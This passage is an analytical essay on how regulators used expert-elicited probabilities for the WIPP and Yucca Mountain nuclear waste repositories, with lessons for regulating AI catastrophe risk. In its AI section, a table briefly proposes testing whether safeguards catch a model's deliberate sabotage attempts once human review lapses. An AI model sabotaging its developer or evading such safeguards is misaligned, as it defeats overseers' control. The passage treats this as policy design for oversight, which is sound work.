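For each trigger, the organisers could first estimate how much it might change the result, as DOE did with the buried volcanoes, and go back to the experts only if the change would matter. But DOE's first estimate of a modest effect did not satisfy the NRC staff, and their objection led to the drilling. Organisers have little incentive to reopen a finished report, so an outside body should be able to insist that they do.

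Just after Wave 9 of LEAP closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension was an obvious candidate to trigger an update, since it might have changed some panellists' minds about whether governments would act before AI accidents became catastrophes. The institute could have repeated the main question the following week.

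## Estimating what future people will do: the WIPP intrusion panels

Volcanologists can count past eruptions, but there is no record of how people treat a nuclear waste repository after they have forgotten what it is. WIPP's safety depended on how those people would behave, because early calculations suggested that waste would stay inside the sealed repository for 50,000 years if nobody disturbed it. The most likely way to exceed the EPA's release limit was therefore for somebody to drill or dig into the repository by accident. In 1990 Sandia National Laboratories, which assessed WIPP's performance for DOE, asked 16 experts how likely such an accident was over 10,000 years. *Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth, 1991) describes the study.

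Sandia wrote to 71 people for nominations and received 126 names. Seventy of the nominees applied, and three professors, including Stephen Hora, chose the panel from them. The organisers formed four teams of four, each with a mix of disciplines such as law, physics, sociology and geography, and named them after where their members lived: Boston, Southwest, Washington A and Washington B. The teams toured the site, trained in probability, worked on the problem for two months, and returned for a taped elicitation. Hora or Detlof von Winterfeldt interviewed them as the normative expert, and Hora later helped write up their answers.

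### Four ways to describe 10,000 years

Each team divided up the problem in its own way. The Boston team listed activities that could disturb the waste, including drilling for oil and gas, archaeology, dam building and reopening WIPP for more waste, then considered what kind of society would do each one. Its estimates depended heavily on what people would remember about WIPP. The team thought archaeologists would dig fifty times as often if WIPP had become a legend as they would if everyone had forgotten it. For an advanced society 3,000 to 10,000 years from now, the four members put the chance that people would still know exactly what WIPP was at 85%, 20%, 20% and zero.

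The team members disagreed even more about wells that inject industrial waste underground. The interviewers had not asked enough about these wells, so they wrote to the members afterwards, and three replied. For a heavily industrialised region in the distant future, the three expected 10, 2 and 0.01 wells per square mile every 1,000 years, which implied chances of 82%, 29% and 1% that a well would reach the waste. They gave no reasons, and Hora and colleagues trusted these replies less than the team's other answers.

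The Washington A team described four possible futures for society's use of natural resources: today's growth continues, extraction surges, war or political upheaval wrecks the region's institutions, or the world stops growing and recycles. On average, members gave an 85% chance of intrusion after a surge or an upheaval and 10% in the recycling world.

One member of this team first guessed a 7% overall chance of intrusion, but the analysts calculated 70% from the same person's answers to separate questions. The 7% guess assumed that guards would protect the site for centuries, while the separate answers assumed no guards. The other three members thought the chance of still having effective guards would halve about every 25 years. The analysts calculated a 41% chance of intrusion from those three members' answers, more than half of it in the first 200 years.

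The Washington B team focused on whether the government would keep "prudent and effective" control of the site. It put the chance of this at 80% for the first 200 years and one in three after that. It also considered nuclear war, deadly new diseases and an attack by extraterrestrials, but judged these too unlikely to affect the result much.

### The oil crew of 5623

*Ten Thousand Years of Solitude?*, the Southwest team's report by Benford, Kirkwood and colleagues, gives the clearest chain of reasoning. The team members were a physicist who also wrote science fiction, a decision analyst, a geographer and a physical scientist who had moved into social science.

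They began with political control. They gave the United States one chance in 1,000 of controlling the site throughout, because few governments last more than a few centuries. In one of their stories, New Mexico has joined a "Free State of Chihuahua" by 2583, and scavengers there find old photographs of WIPP's barrels full of tools and decide to dig up the barrels.

They then asked how technology would develop, and considered a "seesaw" of decline and recovery the most dangerous pattern. In the seesaw story, energy runs short, civilisation declines, and eventually only a few scholars can read the old books. Drilling technology returns before knowledge of nuclear waste does. In 5623 an oil crew finds a strange monument in New Mexico and drills to see if there is oil underneath.

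Finally, each member estimated the chance of intrusion for each pattern. One member's answers, assuming that the US has lost control, were:

| Technology | Chance of this pattern | Chance of intrusion if it happens | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady increase | 50% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Steady decline | 10% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Decline and recovery | 40% | 10% | 4% |

The products add up to about 4%. The same member's answers give about 3% under permanent US control, so the assumption about political control made little difference to this member's estimate. The other members' totals were 3%, 4.6% and 22%. The member with the 22% total thought the seesaw was more likely and more dangerous than the others did. The team agreed on a range of 1% to 25%.

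Benford and colleagues checked this against the drilling record. Companies had drilled about one well a year in the 400 square miles around WIPP. The repository occupies about half a square mile, so a random well had roughly a 0.001 chance per year of hitting it. If people drilled without knowing about the waste for a century in total, the chance would be

0.001 × 100 = 10%

The team's report gives this result as 1%, apparently because of an arithmetic error. The corrected figure equals the chance of intrusion that two members had given for the seesaw, but it is probably too high because the waste rooms fill only part of the half square mile.

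The team also argued that many things must go right for WIPP to remain untouched. If 1,000 independent things each have a 99.9% chance of going right, the chance that they all do is 37%. But the team also estimated that WIPP had at least a 75% chance of escaping intrusion, and did not reconcile the two figures in its report. Nobody knows how many things must go right, or whether they are independent, so the 37% is at best an illustration.

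### How far apart the teams were

| Team | What it estimated | Chance over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | A well for oil or gas hits the waste | 3.7% |
| Southwest | Any intrusion | 8% |
| Washington A | Any intrusion | 41% |
| Washington B | A well for oil or gas hits the waste | 1% |

Hora and colleagues did not combine the teams' answers, because the teams had defined intrusion differently. Boston and Washington B also estimated other activities, which the table leaves out. Both teams' results imply about a 3% chance that archaeologists reach the waste. They agree partly because the Boston team had not estimated how often a dig would get that far, so the analysts used Washington B's figure for both.

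The Southwest and Washington A teams did estimate roughly the same thing, and their answers differ by a factor of five. That gap could have decided whether WIPP met the EPA's standard, which required less than a one-in-ten chance that releases would exceed the permitted quantities. Suppose, for illustration, that any intrusion would release more than the permitted quantities. WIPP would then pass on the Southwest team's average but fail on Washington A's. It would also fail on the estimate of one of the four Southwest members.

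Von Winterfeldt (2014), in the talk *Expert Elicitation and Parametric Decision Analysis*, recalled that the teams had reached similar probabilities, between 1% and 10%. Washington A's 41% and the top of the Southwest team's range both fall outside those bounds. Von Winterfeldt said the numbers "may not mean much", though he took them as a sign that the risk was substantial. He thought the scenarios were the most useful product because they made people think about countermeasures.

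Sandia passed the scenarios to a later panel on warning markers. The marker designers learned that people might approach from the side or from below, that they might speak no present-day language, and that a monument might attract them. Two of the four teams suggested considering no markers at all. Benford and colleagues pointed out that Tutankhamun's tomb escaped robbers because later rubble had hidden it. They proposed a surface marker that would erode within a few centuries and lasting magnetic or acoustic markers underground, but this would give no warning to an oil crew in a recovering civilisation. Benford and colleagues had also seen how quickly markers are neglected. Six miles from WIPP, at the site of an underground nuclear test less than thirty years old, the only marker was already weathered and had moved.

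### The EPA's fixed drilling rate

The EPA's later criteria for WIPP base the drilling rate on past drilling instead of the teams' probabilities. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the Department of Energy (DOE) must assume that people will drill at random times and places for the whole 10,000 years. It must calculate the rate from all the deep drilling in the Delaware Basin, the oil and gas region around WIPP, in the 100 years before its application. DOE (1999) counted holes drilled for oil, gas, potash and sulphur that were deeper than the repository, which is 2,150 feet down. According to the text on FindLaw, DOE must also assume a 1 in 100 chance of mining near the site in each century. The chance of mining at some point in the 10,000 years is then about 63%.

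For drilling, this is far more pessimistic than the panel was. The Boston and Washington B teams expected drilling to stop within 300 to 500 years, when the oil and gas would be gone. Boston estimated 0.86 wells per square mile over the whole 10,000 years, which gave a 3.7% chance of hitting the waste. The historic rate that the analysts used for that team would produce 83 wells per square mile, almost 100 times as many, and these would hit the waste three or four times on average. A rule based on that rate therefore makes an intrusion almost certain.

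The EPA was more lenient about other kinds of intrusion. It treats drilling as the most severe case, so DOE could leave out anything worse, however likely the experts thought it. Washington A, for example, had given a 16% chance to intrusion by mining machines, tunnels and similar methods.

The EPA also limited how much DOE could rely on markers and records. Under the rule, quoted in Department of Energy (2014), DOE can assume a lower drilling rate if it shows that the markers will last and that potential intruders will understand them. This "credit" can last no more than several hundred years, and DOE may never assume that markers eliminate the risk. In its application, DOE used lower drilling rates for the first 700 years, according to EPA's *CARD 33* (1998). The EPA refused the credit when it certified the site in 1998 but left DOE free to ask again.

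The drilling rate can still change. The EPA reviewed new drilling rates, among other changes, when it recertified WIPP in 2022. DOE updates the rate by counting wells, so it doesn't need to convene a new panel on how society will develop.

### One borehole at Yucca Mountain

*Technical Bases for Yucca Mountain Standards* (National Research Council, 1995) also considered human intrusion, but recommended against calculating the risk from it. The report judged that analysts could assess geological processes with reasonable assurance and combine their effects into a single risk figure. It excluded intrusion from that figure because it concluded that science could not support a prediction of whether people would break into the repository.

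The committee knew about the attempts to make such predictions. In April 1994 von Winterfeldt, who had interviewed some of the WIPP teams, reviewed the research for the committee in *Preventing Human Intrusion into a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository*. The committee suggested that, instead of relying on such predictions, the EPA assume an intrusion and ask how well the repository would withstand it.

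The EPA's 2001 standard for Yucca Mountain required DOE to assume that a crew looking for groundwater with today's methods would drill a single hole through a corroded waste container and down to the aquifer without noticing. DOE had to estimate the earliest time this could happen, then show that the dose to someone living nearby would stay within the limit that applied to the undisturbed repository. It did not have to estimate how likely anyone was to drill.

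The EPA made different kinds of stipulation (an assumption that a regulator fixes in advance for everyone) at the two sites. At WIPP it fixed how often people would drill, and at Yucca Mountain it specified a single intrusion and asked only about the consequences.

### Should regulators replace the probability?

The best reason for doing so is that research could not have narrowed the teams' disagreement. When geologists disagreed about buried volcanoes, DOE could drill into them, but nobody can observe what people will do in the year 5623. The teams' answers depended mostly on how long they expected governments and memory of the repository to last.

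A fixed scenario also prevents an applicant from winning approval by making optimistic assumptions about what people will do. One assumption about guards lowered a Washington A member's estimate from 70% to 7%, and an agency that wanted its site approved would have a strong incentive to make that assumption. With the intrusion fixed, DOE can improve its result only by improving the repository, for instance by using containers that are hard to drill through.

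But choosing the scenario is a judgment too, and the EPA made different choices about drilling at the two sites. It assumed a single borehole at Yucca Mountain, while its formula for WIPP implies several hits. Justifying the difference by pointing out that WIPP lies in an oil and gas region and Yucca Mountain does not requires a judgment about how likely people are to drill, which the Yucca Mountain scenario was supposed to avoid. Experts have to explain the probabilities they give, whereas a regulator may never have to explain why it assumed one borehole rather than two.

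A stipulation can also be badly wrong for a particular place. *A Common-Sense Probabilistic Approach to Assessing Inadvertent Human Intrusion* (Black, Hooten and colleagues) describes burial sites for low-level waste at the Nevada Test Site, where analysts had assumed a 100% chance of intrusion over 10,000 years. The land is remote desert, with groundwater more than 250 metres down. In 1996 a panel covering ten disciplines, from sociology to drilling, put the chance at around 10%, and below 1% with well-designed barriers and other controls. The panel expected surface barriers to be 95% effective at keeping drillers off the waste, and thought signs would work less well. Analysts who assume intrusion is certain cannot account for barriers making it less likely.

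But Black and colleagues also avoided predicting future societies. They told the panel to assume today's technology and ways of life, and proposed reviewing the result every 25 years. Their 10% therefore also depends on a stipulated assumption, though a more modest one that later reviewers can correct.

The two methods can be combined, with a fixed scenario supplying the dose in the expected-dose calculation and an elicitation supplying the probability. Suppose the limit is 15 millirem a year and the assumed borehole would give a neighbour 10. The repository passes whether the probability is 1% or 100%, so nobody needs to estimate it. If the borehole would give 60 millirem, the repository passes only if the probability is below 25%. The regulator then has to decide whether to trust an elicited probability or demand a better design.

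### A fixed-scenario test for AI

AI catastrophe also depends on what people choose to do. A developer may release a system too early, a state may seize one, or a criminal may misuse one. Experts who estimate the probability of catastrophe must predict all of these choices, and their disagreements may be as hard to settle as those of the WIPP teams. A regulator could instead assume that someone makes one of these choices and test what happens next.

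| Who makes the choice | What the regulator assumes | What testers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Misuser | Five people with ordinary programming skills steal a model, remove its safeguards and use it for three months | How much more often they break into a test network than a similar group without the model |
| Developer | A company in a hurry gives a model wide access to its own computers, and staff stop reviewing its work for a month | Whether the remaining safeguards detect and stop deliberate test attempts at sabotage |
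| State | A government takes over a company and orders it to remove a model's restrictions | In a rehearsal, how many people would have to cooperate, and how soon a court or legislature would find out |

The regulator would have to fix the details and the pass mark before any company ran the test, as at Yucca Mountain. In the misuse scenario, it might require that the group with the model succeed no more than five percentage points more often than the group without it. If a model failed, the company would have to make it less useful to thieves or stop building it, even if the company argued that nobody would steal it.

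Uplift studies already make the kind of comparison described in the misuse scenario. The state scenario would be much harder to test, because officials in a rehearsal may not behave as they would under real pressure.

Testing one group also doesn't show how many groups will try. If each attack has a 1% chance of succeeding, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. For well-recorded crimes, such as computer break-ins, a regulator could copy the WIPP rule and fix the number of attempts from recent cases. The last 12 months would be a better basis than the last 100 years, and the regulator could add a margin for attacks that AI makes easier. No comparable record exists for a state seizing a model, so it is more honest to assume one event, as the Yucca Mountain approach did.

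The choice of scenario would still hide a judgment. Five thieves with three months are less dangerous than 500 with three years, and companies would press the regulator to assume the smaller numbers. The regulator could make its choice easier to challenge by first asking a panel to write many scenarios, as the WIPP teams did, and then publishing its reasons for rejecting the ones it left out. It should not drop a scenario as severe as Washington A's mining machines just because a rule defines a milder one as the worst case. It should also revise the scenarios with each major model, since waiting 25 years for a review would be far too slow.

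Passing such tests would not give the public a probability of catastrophe, because a company might pass all three and still be dangerous in another way. But a failed test would show a specific weakness that the company could fix, and experts could then focus on estimating how likely the assumed choice is in the cases where the safeguards failed.

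## How regulators, opponents and courts treated elicited numbers

The EPA avoided an argument about the WIPP teams' forecasts by fixing the drilling rate in advance. Where DOE did rely on experts' numbers, its opponents could argue that it should have measured the quantity instead. They could also object to how DOE had chosen the panel, run it or used its answers. Or they could attack the legal standard, since even an accurate estimate doesn't help if the law sets the wrong limit. New Mexico and Nevada tried all three approaches between them, and only attacks on the standard succeeded in court.

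### The EPA's rule for WIPP

The EPA put its requirements for expert judgment into a binding regulation in February 1996, nine months before the NRC staff issued their guidance. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Expert judgment* (2006) gives the text, which is section 194.26 of the criteria for certifying WIPP. DOE could use expert judgment only where it did not replace information that DOE could reasonably have obtained by collecting data or running experiments. If DOE convened a panel, then:

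- the panel needed at least five experts, unless DOE explained why it could not find them
- at least two-thirds had to come from outside DOE and its contractors, or one-third if DOE showed that too few independent experts were available
- nobody could serve who belonged to the teams requesting or using the judgment, or who supervised or reported to the people using it
- DOE had to name every expert and employer, and hand over every expert's opinion, including any it did not use
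- the public had to have a reasonable chance to present scientific views to the panel

The EPA explained in the Federal Register (1996) that it worried DOE might use a panel's answer to one question for another. For example, DOE might ask a geologist how easily water flows through a typical block of salt, then use the answer for the cracked salt around a tunnel, for which the geologist might have given a much higher figure. DOE therefore had to show that it had used each answer for the purpose it had described to the panel. The EPA also wanted public input so that the experts would not see only a narrow selection of evidence.

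The agency first proposed that outsiders make up half the panel even in exceptional cases. It lowered this to one-third because DOE employed or funded so many radioactive waste specialists. It also counted university professors as outsiders if their DOE grants were for research unrelated to WIPP. This definition was generous, because a professor whose laboratory depends on DOE money might hesitate to embarrass the department whatever the grant is for.

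The EPA would not put some questions to experts at all. It had found no acceptable method for predicting future societies, so it told DOE to assume that everything except geology, groundwater and climate would stay as it is today.

### Six experts and one uncertain input

When DOE applied for WIPP's certification in October 1996, it reported no expert elicitations. According to EPA's *CARD No. 26 Expert Judgment* (1998), the agency's reviewers then found 149 inputs to the performance assessment that came from "professional judgment" and lacked adequate records. A rule on formal panels has little effect if the applicant's staff can choose numbers informally. EPA asked DOE to explain where the numbers came from, and DOE improved its records enough to justify 148 of them.

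The exception was the size of the waste particles. If a drill hit the repository, pressurised gas could blow loose waste up the borehole, and fine particles would escape more easily than large lumps. Nobody could measure how big the particles would be after the drums had rusted and the salt had crushed them, so on 25 April 1997 the EPA ordered DOE to have an expert panel estimate the size.

DOE held the elicitation from 5 to 9 May. It had sent about 2,900 announcements to agencies, newspapers, radio stations and public interest groups, and it set aside afternoon and evening sessions for the public. Two of the six experts were DOE contractors, so the panel only just met the requirement that two-thirds of its members be independent of DOE. A court reporter transcribed the interviews and discussions. The EPA observed the sessions and audited the records, and recommended only that DOE send a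 postcard to everyone who had commented.

The final report came out on 3 June, less than six weeks after the order.

The number used in the assessment differed somewhat from the panel's own. The experts estimated the initial sizes of the waste particles, described how corrosion, crushing and cementing would change them, and supplied a spreadsheet that combined these effects. Wang (1997) explained in *Estimate WIPP Waste Particle Sizes Based on Expert Elicitation Results* that Sandia did not use the spreadsheet because Sandia's models did not calculate all the chemistry it needed, and because the spreadsheet's treatment of cementing did not match the panel's written report. The experts had also counted particles, whereas the models needed volumes. In Wang's example, a mixture has 10 particles 1 cm across and 1,000 particles 0.1 cm across. The small ones make up 99% of the particles but only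 about 9% of the volume.

Wang used the panel's other judgments to calculate an average size between 1 mm and 10 cm. DOE's original range, 40 micrometres to 20 cm, had included much finer particles and so allowed for higher releases. The elicitation therefore suggested that DOE's poorly documented assumption had been pessimistic. Wang reported that one panel member, Mike Gross, agreed with the objections to the spreadsheet. Wang did not mention the other five members.

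The EPA had ordered the elicitation because gas might blow out waste. When DOE reran the assessment, it sampled the volume of that waste directly and instead used the elicited particle sizes to work out how easily drilling fluid would wear waste off the sides of the borehole. The EPA's rule on an elicitation's purpose meant this use had to be checked, and the EPA accepted it because DOE had given the panel a supplementary statement about the intended use.

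According to EPA's *Parameter Justification Report* (1998), the EPA had DOE change 22 inputs for the rerun. The Federal Register (1998) reports that average releases rose but stayed at about a tenth of the limits. Some commenters wanted the worst plausible value for certain inputs. The EPA refused because its standard required a reasonable expectation of compliance and applied the limits to the average result. A separate group of peer reviewers found the quantities DOE had used to model how gas would blow waste out reasonable but rejected the model itself, which shows that a panel can estimate an input well and the model using it can still be wrong.

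Although 2,900 announcements went out, the panel revised its report in response to only one public commenter, the Environmental Evaluation Group, and judged the other comments to be outside its task. *Evaluation of the WIPP Project's Compliance with the EPA Radiation Protection Standards* (Neill, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 1998) describes the group's job as independent technical evaluation of WIPP to protect public health. The group had engineers and scientists who could follow the calculations. Opening a technical record to the public helps much more when somebody pays for reviewers of that kind.

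### New Mexico's lawsuits

New Mexico sued over the certification criteria before the EPA had issued any certification. It argued, among other things, that they were too vague to count as criteria and that the EPA should not let DOE claim that warning markers would reduce drilling. The US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit rejected every argument on 6 June 1997, according to ELR's summary, *New Mexico v. EPA* (1997).

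The court accepted that nobody had a sure method for predicting how well a marker would work, but it thought the EPA was sensible to let DOE try to justify assuming that markers would make drilling less likely. The judges asked only whether the agency had made a reasonable choice, and did not estimate how many drillers a marker would deter. The EPA later rejected DOE's claim. Opponents then challenged the repository's certification, and the same court upheld it in June 1999.

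An opponent who wants to dispute a number is better off doing so while the agency is still deciding, because appeals courts usually defer to the agency on technical matters.

### Nevada and the cost of data

Nevada raised its main objection to elicitation while the NRC staff were drafting their guidance. In a letter of 15 May, the Nevada Agency for Nuclear Projects (1996) welcomed the emphasis on documentation but complained that the draft made cost and practicality prominent reasons for asking experts. DOE's priorities changed from year to year with its budget, so work that seemed necessary one year could seem impractical the next.

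The letter's example was a steep change in the groundwater level north of Yucca Mountain. DOE had considered the change important when it had more money for drilling and testing, but later seemed to have decided, by informal judgment, that it did not need to know the cause. Nevada also pointed out that a decision to stop collecting data can lead to large uncertainties and rival models, two of the NRC's four reasons for considering an elicitation, so DOE could in effect create the conditions that justified asking experts.

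Nevada's two main requests were that DOE be required to record why it had chosen expert elicitation, so that a reviewer years later could tell whether the reason was cost, and that the NRC make clear that safety was its priority.

Kotra and colleagues printed their replies with the final guidance. They denied that the guidance allowed DOE to weigh cost against safety, since DOE would have to comply with the NRC's regulations however it obtained its numbers. They added a phrase about the agency's "paramount responsibility to protect public health and safety", but declined to add anything about recording the decision to elicit because they thought the guidance already made this clear.

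Nevada had the stronger argument on documentation. The list of records in the NRC's ninth step covers the questions, the answers and the reasoning behind them, but does not explicitly include the measurements DOE had considered and rejected. In its guidance for WIPP, the EPA did ask DOE to explain why it had not obtained data and, where relevant, to estimate how much time and effort an experiment would have taken. Documenting this would have taken DOE a few pages per elicitation.

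The NRC staff were right, though, that a cheap method can produce an adequate safety case. If a repository would pass even with the most pessimistic plausible value for an input, spending millions to measure it is a waste. Nevada's complaint is strongest for inputs that could change the result, such as the number of buried volcanoes. DOE first relied on a calculation for that number and drilled only after the staff objected.

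In response to the draft, DOE objected to the staff issuing further guidance on which parts of a performance assessment were suitable for elicitation, because it regarded that choice as one for its own managers. The staff kept the option of issuing such guidance but had no plans to do so.

### Was the volcanic frequency far too low?

The most serious scientific challenge was to the volcanic panel's average of 15 intersections per billion years. Perry and Youngs (2002), in *The Geologic Basis for Volcanic Hazard Assessment*, reported that most published estimates from independent groups fell between 1 and 100 per billion years. But they listed three developments that might raise the figure. Some researchers thought the crust near the site had gone through episodes of unusually rapid stretching, others suspected that a hot region of the mantle lay beneath it, and the aerial survey had found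 evidence of buried volcanoes.

Some studies put the chance of magma entering the repository as high as one in a million per year, almost 70 times the panel's average. That is a 1% chance over 10,000 years.

Coleman, Marsh and Abramson (2004), in *Testing Claims About Volcanic Disruption of a Potential Geologic Repository*, tested the high figure against the geological record. Coleman and Abramson worked for the NRC but were giving their own views. They began with the fact that nobody had found a dike in the rock where the tunnels would go. A simplified calculation shows why this matters. The rock is about 13 million years old, so at one intersection per million years about 13 dikes should have cut through it. The chance of none would be

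e⁻¹³ ≈ 2 in a million

Coleman and colleagues concluded that frequencies above 200 per billion years did not fit the absence of dikes. Their conclusion assumes that geologists would have found any dikes present.

They also calculated how many volcanoes the whole region should have produced if magma had been cutting through the site at the high rate. They used a program developed for the NRC that can account for variations in gravity that reflect the structure of the crust.

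| Period | Volcanoes expected at 1,000 intersections per billion years | Volcanoes known |
|---|---|---|
| Last 1 million years | 40 to 96 | At most 8 |
| Last 100,000 years | 4 to 10 | 1 |

(The expected numbers roughly double if the program ignores gravity. The eight known volcanic events cover the last 1.8 million years.)

The first row is very strong evidence. If the true average were 40, the chance of eight or fewer would be about one in a billion, and geologists are unlikely to have missed more than 30 young volcanoes. The second row matters because critics could argue that a new burst of activity had begun recently, which would make the long-term average irrelevant. This evidence is weaker, because there would still be a 9% chance of seeing one volcano or none if the average were 4.

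Coleman and colleagues set out to show that the critics' figure was too high. Their own estimate was 54 per billion years, with an upper bound of 97. That is more than three times the 1996 panel's average and slightly above the top of its 90% range, though it falls inside the wider range that DOE's second panel gave in 2008. The critics' figure was probably far too high, but the top of the 1996 panel's range was probably too low.

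DOE's contractor, Bechtel SAIC, also responded to the new evidence. Its *Characterize Framework for Igneous Activity at Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2004) recalculated the panel's result for a new tunnel layout and added hypothetical hidden volcanoes to the experts' models to see how much the frequency would change. It also considered a possible hot region in the mantle. The report documented the rival theories, but the contractor's analysts were now making judgments that the panel had never made, much as Wang had done with the particle sizes at WIPP.

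### The time limit in court

While geologists argued about the frequency, Nevada won its most important court case on the EPA's choice of time period. In 1987 a federal appeals court in Boston had already sent back parts of the agency's 1985 standard for radioactive waste, partly because the EPA had not properly explained why it protected individuals for only 1,000 years. In 1993 the EPA issued amended rules that extended the period to 10,000 years.

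In 1992, Congress passed a law telling the EPA to issue a standard for Yucca Mountain "based upon and consistent with" the advice of the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy advised the EPA to assess the time of greatest risk, but the EPA chose a 10,000-year limit. It defended this as a policy decision, arguing that the uncertainties grew with time and that other waste standards used the same period.

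In *Nuclear Energy Institute v. EPA*, decided in July 2004, the D.C. Circuit struck down the 10,000-year limit, holding that Congress had required the EPA to follow the Academy's findings and that the EPA had rejected one of them. The judges did not say that the Academy was right about the science or that 10,000 years was unreasonable in itself. They also struck down the matching part of the NRC's licensing rule. The court rejected most of Nevada's other arguments, including a constitutional challenge to the choice of the site. It also rejected the nuclear industry's objection to a separate limit for groundwater.

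The ruling made several elicited probabilities more important, though none was at issue in the case. The panel's estimate of 15 intersections per billion years had not changed, but it now had to support a prediction for a period 100 times as long. At that rate, the chance of at least one intersection is about 0.015% in 10,000 years and 1.5% in a million.

### In front of the licensing board

The volcanic probability could next be disputed at the NRC's licensing hearing. Kotra and colleagues had warned that a sound elicitation might not win DOE's case and that a flawed one would weaken it. A licensing board would hear evidence on disputed points and could give an elicited probability any weight it chose. NRC staff could not predict whether a board would trust an elicitation panel more than experts who had given their opinions in some other way.

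Documents from an elicitation could therefore become evidence. A panel member might also appear as a witness, and Nevada's lawyers could compare the testimony with the reasons that expert had written years before. The record could help DOE show that ten scientists had considered a rival theory, or help Nevada show that they had not.

DOE's June 2008 application relied on the 1996 panel because the second panel had not yet published its report. Nevada filed 229 contentions, or formal objections for a licensing board to decide. In several of them, Nevada attacked the volcanic estimate, arguing that DOE had relied on the old panel despite newer data and had left out other theories of how magma forms. The licensing boards admitted most of the state's contentions in May 2009, including challenges to the volcanic estimate. To have a contention admitted, Nevada had to show a genuine dispute on a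 relevant issue, but it did not have to prove its claim.

The hearing might have found that the dispute made little difference. DOE's application put the highest average dose at 0.24 millirem a year during the first 10,000 years and 2 millirem during the rest of the million years. The critics' frequency was about 60 times the one DOE used. If volcanoes had caused the entire dose, multiplying both figures by 60 would give:

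- first 10,000 years: 0.24 × 60 ≈ 14 millirem, against a limit of 15
- up to a million years: 2 × 60 = 120 millirem, against a limit of 100

Earthquakes also caused much of the dose, so the increase would have been smaller. On this rough calculation, the repository would have failed in the later period only if volcanoes accounted for more than about five-sixths of the dose. Nevada could therefore have been right about the volcanoes and still failed to show that the repository was unsafe. But the calculation uses DOE's own model of how magma would affect the waste containers, which a board would have had to examine.

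In October 2014, the NRC's technical staff published their evaluation of the repository's safety after closure and accepted DOE's estimate of the volcanic probability. Their evaluation did not settle Nevada's contentions, because the staff are one of the parties in a licensing hearing and only the boards and the commissioners can decide them.

The hearing never resumed, so DOE's record, which had persuaded the staff, was never tested by cross-examination. No board has ruled on whether the 1996 panel's answers were still good enough in 2008, whether DOE had wrongly excluded other theories, or how much weight an elicited probability deserves against the testimony of a state's own volcanologist.

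### Do AI laws ask for risk estimates?

AI law requires much less than either repository standard did. The EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over an AI system. Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, but the estimate can be a category such as "moderate" instead of a number.

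California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of the largest models. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess such risks and summarise their assessments when they release a new model, but they don't have to publish a probability. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach and applies from January 2027.

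California also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though it protects reasonable statements made in good faith. The aim is sensible, but the rule may discourage developers from publishing numbers, because critics can test a stated 0.5% chance of catastrophe far more easily than a statement that the risk is "low". If lawmakers want estimates that people can check, they will have to require numbers from every developer.

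Outsiders also have little opportunity to challenge a company's estimate, whereas Nevada had a right to take part in the licensing hearing. Under SB 53, only the state's attorney general can sue a developer for breaking the transparency rules. In the EU, the Commission's AI Office receives the companies' detailed reports, while the public may see only a summary. An official panel of scientists can alert the office to a dangerous model, but it cannot demand a hearing.

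Opponents also cannot challenge a limit as Nevada did, because neither law sets one. Companies define their own risk thresholds under both the code and SB 53. A company whose estimate exceeds its threshold could raise the threshold, and an opponent would have no equivalent of the Academy's advice to cite in court.

### A record that an outsider could contest

A regulator could fix part of this without deciding how much risk is acceptable, by requiring a company that relies on expert judgment to file the kind of record that the EPA required for WIPP.

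| Possible objection | What the company should have to file |
|---|---|
| It should have run a test instead | The tests it considered, with the time and cost of each, and why it rejected them |
| It chose a friendly panel | Each expert's employer and financial links to the company, with identities open to an independent auditor |
| It asked a misleading question | The exact wording, the background material and a transcript |
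| It ignored the experts who were most worried | Every expert's answer and reasons, including any it did not use |
| It misused the answers | Each step from the experts' answers to the published rating |
| It set the threshold to suit the result | The threshold, with proof that the company fixed it before the panel met |

The last step before publication, turning the experts' answers into a verdict, is the easiest to hide. Suppose a company asks six biologists for the chance that a new model will help someone kill more than 50 people within a year. They answer 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 8%. The company's threshold is 1%, so it takes the median, 0.75%, and publishes only the word "acceptable". The mean is almost 2%, but an outsider would need to see the six answers to know there was a reason to ask why the company had not used it.

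Some of this material would be dangerous to publish, since an expert's reasons might describe which step in making a pathogen is hardest and how a model helps with it. The company could give the full transcript to the regulator and publish the numbers without those details. The regulator could then pay a small independent group with security clearance to read everything, as the Environmental Evaluation Group did for WIPP. These reviewers would need the right to question the company's staff and to publish their conclusions without the company's approval.

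DOE took less than six weeks to convene the particle-size panel, transcribe its discussions, take public comments on a draft and publish the final report. It could move this quickly because the EPA had asked about one input instead of the safety of the whole repository. The 18-month volcanic study would have been far too slow for an industry that releases new models every few months. An AI company concerned about delay could limit elicitation to the one or two judgments that matter most to its decision to release a model.

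## Where the comparison between repositories and AI fails

An elicited probability is only as reliable as the evidence behind it, even when the public record of the elicitation is complete. The repository panels had five advantages that a panel on AI catastrophe lacks, and each missing advantage weakens a different step of the NRC's procedure.

### A record of past events

The volcanologists could study a record of 11 million years of eruptions near Yucca Mountain. The latest eruptions came in three episodes during the Pleistocene, according to Perry and colleagues. The organisers gave every expert this record as background (step 4). Organisers of an AI panel have no such record, because no AI catastrophe of the size they ask about has happened.

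A record with no events can still be informative if it is long enough. If events happen at a constant average rate and three are expected over a period, the chance of seeing none is e⁻³, or about 5%. A period of T years without an event is therefore strong evidence against any rate above 3 ÷ T. For the 13-million-year-old rock at Yucca Mountain, which has no known dikes, the limit is

3 ÷ 13,000,000 ≈ 230 per billion years

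This is close to the limit of 200 that Coleman and colleagues calculated. Four years have passed since the release of ChatGPT without an AI catastrophe, but that only gives an upper limit of 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75 per year, which is about a 50% chance of catastrophe every year. Almost nobody thinks the risk is that high, so those four years barely narrow the estimates. Starting the count in the 1950s would lower the limit to about 4% a year, but the computers of that time could not have killed millions of people.

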